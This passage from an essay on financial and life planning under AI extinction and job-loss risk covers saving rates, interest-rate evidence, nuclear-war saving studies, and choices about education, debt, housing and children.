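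3. How bad would it be to have bet wrongly? A careful saver who dies at 45 has missed some holidays, but a man who spent everything and lives to 85 may be poor for twenty years.

### Saving when death is possible

In 1965 the economist Menahem Yaari worked out how people should spread their spending over a life of uncertain length. Economists measure impatience with a discount rate: at 3% a year, a pleasure next year counts for about 3% less than the same pleasure today. Yaari showed that the yearly chance of dying adds to this rate. A 1% chance of extinction within 20 years adds about 0.05 percentage points, a 10% chance adds about 0.5, and a 50% chance adds about 3.5.

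Yaari also considered annuities, which pay an income until death. They can cancel the effect of ordinary mortality because people who die early leave their money in the pool, which raises the return for survivors. Annuities cannot do the same for extinction, because there would be no survivors to pay.

Suppose the 30-year-old earns the same amount every year until he is 65 and will die at 85 unless AI kills him first. He has no state pension and cannot borrow. His investments earn 3% a year after inflation, he also discounts future well-being at 3% a year, and an extra dollar is worth half as much to him when he spends twice as much. If AI posed no danger, he should spend the same amount every year, which means saving 19.5% of his earnings while he works. The danger gives him a reason to spend more at first and less later.

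| Chance of extinction within 20 years | Share of income to save at 30 if the danger ends after 20 years | If it lasts for life |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.0% | 18.7% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| 50% | Nothing until about 38 | Nothing until about 46 |

At a 10% risk, the saver puts away about a third less at first if he expects the danger to end. If it does end and he is still alive, he will live on about 3% less from age 50 than if he had ignored AI. At a 50% risk, he will live on about 17% less. Someone who minded uneven spending twice as much would adjust less, saving about 17% of his income at the 10% risk.

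An employer's matching contribution can outweigh the risk of not living to spend the money. At a 3% annual return, $100 grows to about $281 in 35 years. If the employer adds another $100, the total is $563, and even someone with only a 50% chance of living to spend it can expect $281 on average. A Roth retirement account also makes it easier for worried American savers to change their minds, because they can withdraw their own contributions, though not the earnings, at any time without tax or penalty.

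### Futures of plenty and futures without wages

The calculation so far assumes that a man who survives will need his savings as much as he would have without AI. He will hardly need them if AI makes everyone rich, but they may be most of what he has if AI eliminates paid work.

In an invented example, he faces a 10% chance of extinction, a 50% chance of an ordinary future, a 20% chance of a rich future in which he can spend ten times as much, and a 20% chance of a future without wages in which he can spend only a quarter as much. A saved dollar is worth 1 to him in the ordinary future, 0.1 in the rich one, 4 in the one without wages and nothing if he is dead. Weighted by probability, these values add up to 0.5 + 0.02 + 0.8 = 1.32, compared with 1 if AI changed nothing. The next table keeps the three surviving futures in the same proportions.

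| Chance of extinction | Value of a saved dollar if every surviving future is ordinary | With the rich and wageless futures | If investments also double in the wageless one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 1.45 | 2.33 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.32 | 2.12 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1.18 |

A fairly modest chance of losing one's wages thus adds more to the reason to save than a 10% chance of extinction takes away. It can even offset a 50% chance of extinction if the owners of capital do well when workers do not. A person who puts the risk at 50% and still saves hard can be consistent if he is saving against poverty. The argument assumes that he keeps what he owns. His savings would be worth nothing to him if a government confiscated them or AI systems took control of the economy.

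*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI replaces all human labour at an uncertain date, and each household's share of the income from AI depends on its wealth at that moment. Each household saves more to get a larger share, but because they all do, nobody gets ahead and everyone has less to spend in the meantime. In the model, households save around 80% of output at first, and one-year interest rates reach 10% to 16%. If wealth did not affect these shares, rates would be about 3%, and households would spend more than they produced for the first 5 to 12 years because they would expect to be richer later.

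Maresca admits that the saving rates are extreme. His model leaves out extinction and gives every household the same starting wealth, so it reveals little about how poorer households would fare against much richer ones. In the main version, a household with half the average wealth would get half the average share. Maresca also considers versions in which the share rises more steeply with wealth, which he finds plausible. In the steepest, the same household would get only a sixteenth of the average share. Ordinary savings would then help a household through a few bad years but would not buy much of the new economy.

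### What interest rates can show

If many people expected either extinction or sudden riches, they would save less and borrow more, and interest rates would rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from a standard formula for the interest rate after inflation:

*r* = ρ + *g*/σ

Here ρ is the discount rate, which includes the risk of death, *g* is the growth of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. If ρ is 1%, *g* is 1% and σ is 1, the interest rate is 2%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%.

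In an earlier post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that real interest rates at horizons of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either such powerful AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it. Low rates are much better evidence about explosive growth than about extinction. By the same formula, a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years would raise interest rates by only half a percentage point, which would be easy to miss among the other things that affect them.

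Interest rates have moved by more than that without anyone being sure why. Many estimates of the US natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had faded, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. But in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) added up the changes in the natural rate in the three days around each important AI release and found a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points.

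*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) likewise found that yields on long-term American government bonds fell around the dates of 30 AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. They fell mainly around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner, although the simple theory predicts that yields should then rise. Perhaps each release made investors think an extreme outcome, good or bad, was a little less likely. Or the gains from AI may go mostly to wealthy people, who save much of their income and buy safe bonds with it. Andrews and Farboodi say their data cannot settle which explanation is right.

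Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero, and shares return over 20 percentage points more than safe assets. A saver who held only government bonds would miss nearly all of that boom. Other people expect AI to make capital scarce, which would raise returns for savers of every kind. A Reuters columnist cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will invest $7.6 trillion in AI over five years, and reports a growing consensus that this will raise interest rates. If a saver's return rose from 3% to 5%, $100 saved at age 30 would grow to about $552 by age 65, instead of $281.

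Given these disagreements, a couple cannot read P(doom) off the bond market, and low interest rates should neither reassure nor alarm them much.

### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

The economist Joel Slemrod tested whether fear of catastrophe makes people save less. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), he added the perceived threat of nuclear war to a standard equation for the American saving rate after 1945. One of his measures of that threat was the Doomsday Clock, on which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* shows how close it thinks the world is to disaster. Americans saved less when the threat seemed greater. However, a single country's history contains only a few large swings in fear, and taxes, inflation and pensions changed over the same decades.

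*Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod, 1990) compared 19 rich countries between 1981 and 1984. Where the share of people who thought a world war likely was ten percentage points higher, private saving was 4.1 percentage points lower. That difference is too large to be only the effect of fear. If nobody else changed their behaviour, the extra tenth of the population would each have to cut their saving by about 41% of their income, and few people save that much. Countries with more fear of war probably also differed in other ways that affected saving.

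The third study, *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992), surveyed individual Americans by telephone in April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving at all, and they planned to save less. This remained true after Russett and Slemrod allowed for income, age and several psychological traits. It is the most convincing of the three studies, but it had only 431 respondents, and people who are gloomy about war may also be gloomy about their jobs in ways that a telephone survey misses.

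At the end of 1983, Gallup found that 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more. If they had expected to die in it, that would have been a hazard rate of about 7% a year, twice the highest one in the savings table, and half the country should have stopped saving. It did not. By 1989 the share had fallen to 29%, yet Americans' personal saving rate fell over those years too. Fear of war may have reduced saving, but other things clearly mattered more. (Chow and colleagues cite these studies in support of their theory but report some of the results the wrong way round, as though fear had increased saving.)

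There is stronger evidence on how people respond to changes in their own life expectancy. Chow and colleagues describe research in Malawi, where a new AIDS treatment reached some places before others. People who could expect to live longer because of it saved more and spent more on education. In another study there, researchers corrected villagers' overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live, and the villagers invested more in farming and livestock. This suggests that people do change their plans when they expect a shorter or longer future, at least when they have good reason to expect it and it affects them in particular.

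### The case for changing little

One writer, whose job indirectly supports AI safety work, argues that people should mostly keep their life plans. The writer reasons that apocalyptic moods spread easily, as they have among young people worried about climate change, and that technology forecasts are usually poor. The writer therefore divides other people's elaborate forecasts by at least five, which reduces Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI this century to 2%. That is close to an American's lifetime chance of dying of an opioid overdose, about 1.5%, and hardly anyone avoids having children for fear of overdoses. The writer advises wearing a seat belt and perhaps putting a little money into a pension.

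A reader replied that this is mainly an argument for a lower probability. It doesn't help people who still believe in 10% or 50% after hearing it. Dividing by five is also hard to defend as a general rule, because surprises can increase a danger as well as reduce it. The advice nearly holds at 10%, where the saver in the example still puts away 13.5% of his income, but it fails at 50%.

A stronger reply is that AI could upset a life plan without killing anyone. Someone who put the chance of extinction at zero would still have to ask whether the career they are training for will exist.

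Another person described seeking counselling after their timeline shortened by about 20 years within a few months, which felt like a terminal diagnosis. They took antidepressants, which helped, and moved into work on AI risk. They still save for retirement, but they spend more freely and host more parties for the people they love. Apart from the career change, they could reverse these steps within a month if their forecast changed again.

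### Study, debt, health and housing

The same three questions give different answers for different plans.

| Plan | When the benefit comes | How reversible it is | If a person bets on a catastrophe that never comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving for retirement | After decades | Easy to adjust, costly to catch up late | Less money in old age |
| A long degree | After 4 to 10 years | A student on leave can usually return | Lower pay, or a profession missed |
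| Borrowing to spend | At once, with the cost later | Hard to escape | Years of repayments |
| Looking after one's health | Partly at once, mostly late | Some damage is permanent | Illness and an earlier death |
| Buying a home | At once | The owner can sell, at a cost | Years of rent, perhaps a less settled life |

The best evidence on education comes from Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder that lowers life expectancy to about 60. Chow and colleagues report that people who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But carriers know that they will develop the disease, whereas a student who fears AI is usually guessing at a probability.

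Suppose a four-year degree costs $40,000 a year in fees and lost pay, and raises a graduate's pay for the next 40 years. At 3% interest, it has to add about $7,300 a year to be worth the money. If the danger lasts for life, this rises to $8,000 at the 10% risk and $12,800 at the 50% risk. If there is no extinction risk but AI eliminates the graduate's pay advantage 15 years after the course began, the degree has to add $18,100 a year until then. The future of the profession therefore matters more than P(doom) to a student deciding what to study. Long, narrow training such as surgery is riskier than a general degree, though a student who would enjoy the studying has less to lose either way. Anyone tempted to drop out because of AI would do better to ask for a year's leave first.

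Debt reverses the order, since the borrower spends first and repays later. He would never have to repay if the world ended first, but the hazard rate lowers the effective interest rate on an 8% loan only to about 7.5% at the 10% risk and 4.5% at the 50% risk. Even at the 50% risk, he has a 71% chance of being alive in ten years and still having to repay. One critic of Chow and colleagues compared borrowing in the expectation that the world will end to bad play at cards, because a good player who is losing plays as if the cards that could still save him will come. Debt is also worst in the future without wages, where the borrower could not earn the money to repay it.

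The case for healthy habits depends more on the futures in which AI goes well. Lifelong smokers die about ten years early on average, so a man with an even chance of being killed by AI before he is 50 still loses about five years of life expectancy by smoking. He could lose many more if AI leads to medicine that slows ageing and he dies too early to benefit from it. Exercise improves his sleep this week, so it would be worth doing even if he had only a few years left.

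For someone with a short timeline, a house is a better purchase than a pension because it provides somewhere to live immediately. Its future value is hard to predict. Chow and colleagues point out that land could become very valuable if AI can replace workers but not land, though higher interest rates would lower its price. The greater danger is a mortgage that the owner can pay only while two people have jobs. A cheaper house, or a year of repayments kept in the bank, would protect the family if they lost those jobs for whatever reason.

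### How having a child differs

Having a child creates another person who has to bear AI risk, while retirement savings, education and other long-term plans do not. Savers may also give their own later years less weight because they are impatient, but impatience wouldn't justify parents giving less weight to their child's later years.

The saver can also adjust gradually. If his estimate of the risk rises from 1% to 10%, he can save 13.5% of his income instead of 19%, and he can go back if it falls. A couple deciding whether to have a child cannot make a partial commitment or reverse the decision later. Postponing is also riskier for them, because they cannot recover the fertility they lose by waiting, whereas a man who begins saving at 38 can make up much of the difference by saving more.

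Someone who expects a catastrophe in 15 years has a good reason to save less for retirement, because the benefits of a pension come late. The same reason does not count against having a child, who may enjoy life from the first year, and many parents enjoy those years too.

Having a child also gives a couple more reason to save, because if wages vanish, they will have to support someone who may never earn anything. Locking the money into an account meant only for university fees is risky, since the child may need it for rent.
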